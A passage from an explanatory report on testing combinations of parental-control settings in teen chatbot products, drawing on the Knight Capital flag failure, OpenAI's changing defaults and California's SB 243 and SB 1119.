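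The simplest remedy is to keep basic crisis help outside the settings. The lock screen, the filter's stock refusal and the error page could all show a hotline number as fixed text, which would work without the model or the settings service. A fixed message can't respond to what the teenager has written, but it gives nobody a reason to fake a crisis to get around Quiet hours.

### Knight Capital's reused flag

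In 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after giving an old setting a new meaning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened in its order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

1. Until 2003, Knight's order-routing system had a feature called Power Peg. It split a customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter stopped it when it had filled the original order.
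2. Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the system and didn't retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote code for a new trading programme. It reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, intending to delete the old code.
4. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.
5. On August 1, orders arrived with the flag on. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders.

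In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades by Knight's system. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case.

This was an interaction failure, because it needed both the flag and the old code. A test on any of the seven updated servers would have passed.

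AI products can fail in the same way. If a company reuses a stored setting for a new purpose, an old version of its phone app may still apply the old meaning. The company can avoid this by giving each new meaning a new name or by deleting old code promptly. In *Configuration knobs considered harmful*, Kennelly (2021) argues that flags help engineers move from one version to another but go stale if kept for long.

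The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A chatbot company could run a similar check by counting the chats that begin during Study hours without the tutoring instructions.

Deleting code is less effective when a setting works through a model. A server couldn't run Power Peg once Knight had removed it, but removing a persona from a menu doesn't remove the model's ability to imitate it. Good Rudi, for example, spoke in the voices of Grok's adult companions. Knight's losses also made the failure obvious within an hour, but harmful replies in private conversations could continue for months before anyone reported them.

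### Changes that should trigger new tests

Knight's untested change in 2005 did no harm for seven years. A team can avoid a similar delay by deciding in advance which tests each kind of change requires:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model | Every setting that works through the model, including personas and the age mode, and every filter that scores its replies |
| New persona | The persona with the age mode and the other safety settings, in long conversations as well as short ones |
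| New surface | Whether each setting and alert applies there at all |
| New default | New accounts, and existing accounts whose owners never changed the setting |

A tester can check a new persona without repeating the whole set of tests by selecting it and running the seven configurations that cover every pair of parental controls. The results include the persona with every combination of any two controls. At 300 replies per configuration, the test takes 2,100 replies.

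New alerts also need testing in every mode and product. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had begun to notify some parents with linked accounts when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over a serious concern about violence. Only conversations in Chat mode can trigger these alerts, so a parent won't be notified about the same words in ChatGPT Work, Codex or voice mode.

An existing setting can also gain new values. On August 1, 2026, parents could schedule only one block of Quiet hours, but by late October they could schedule several. A test written in August would have missed the case where two blocks together shadow Study hours.

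Companies update models often, and running every test each time would be expensive. A reasonable minimum is to test the default configuration and the most dangerous combinations before every release, and the full array before a major one.

### The changing default for "Improve the model for everyone"

OpenAI has published different defaults for the setting that lets it use teenagers' conversations to improve its models:

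| Date | Number of parental settings | Documented default |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2025 | 6 | Not stated, but on in a screenshot |
| August 1, 2026 | 9 | Off |
| October 28, 2026 | 11 | Enabled |
| November 30, 2026 | 11 | On |

The "Off" comes from OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an earlier version of the current help page. The launch screenshot is weak evidence of the defaults because it also shows image generation off, which isn't the documented setting. But OpenAI told parents in the same announcement that they could "opt out" of model training, which suggests training was on by default.

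Region is an unlikely explanation. The October and November versions mention regional differences for saved memories but none for model training, and the August version mentions none at all.

A product change fits the dates better. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, and Engadget's guide, written after the launch, lists the setting as on by default. But OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't mention the training default. The August page could also have been wrong, especially if the setting had been on since 2025.

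OpenAI also doesn't explain what happened to accounts that families linked while the page listed the default as "Off", so those parents have to check the switch. A dated public list of changes to defaults would have answered both questions, and testers could use it to see when to repeat their tests.

### California's rules on settings for minors

California has two laws that affect these settings. The first, SB 243, has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Operators must have a procedure for referring users to crisis services when those users express suicidal thoughts.

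SB 243 also requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and provide a break reminder "by default" at least every three hours during continuing interactions. It is unclear whether opening a new chat restarts the three hours, as it seems to in ChatGPT.

Newsom signed the second law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law, which builds on the framework of the ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had jointly backed and then dropped.

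The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the bill as it stood on June 25, and the final text may differ. In that version, operators had until July 1, 2027 to comply. It goes further than ChatGPT's current parental controls in several ways:

| SB 1119 in June 2026 | ChatGPT in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No memory of past conversations unless a parent consents, and deletion within 48 hours | Saved memories on by default where available |
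| At most one hour per conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | Quiet hours, but no parental control for total time |
| No push notifications during specified hours, unless a parent changes this | No parental control for this |
| Prompt notice to a parent if a child changes or disables a control | Teen can't change the controls while linked, and the parent gets a notice if the teen unlinks |

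If these terms survived, OpenAI would have to change several defaults by mid-2027, and each change would call for new tests.

Some of the required settings could also conflict with one another. Deleting conversations after 48 hours protects privacy, but it could remove warning signs that build up over weeks. A teenager could reach the two-hour limit while discussing suicide. The committee's summary also requires the product to give a child in crisis timely support, but it doesn't specify which rule takes priority.

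As the committee summarizes them, neither law explicitly requires companies to test combinations of settings. SB 1119 comes closest, because its risk assessment covers the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation". A cautious company might take "configuration" to include combinations, but another could assess only the defaults. The bill also requires annual interface tests of whether families can find, understand and use the controls.

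A California Senate press release describes a risk assessment to be done before any new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot is released. Switching to a new model would presumably count as a substantial modification, but adding a new persona or changing a default might not.

In the June version, independent annual audits begin 180 days after California's attorney general adopts rules for them. The attorney general must adopt those rules by January 1, 2028, so the first audits might not start until late June of that year. The rules could require auditors to report which combinations of settings they tested.
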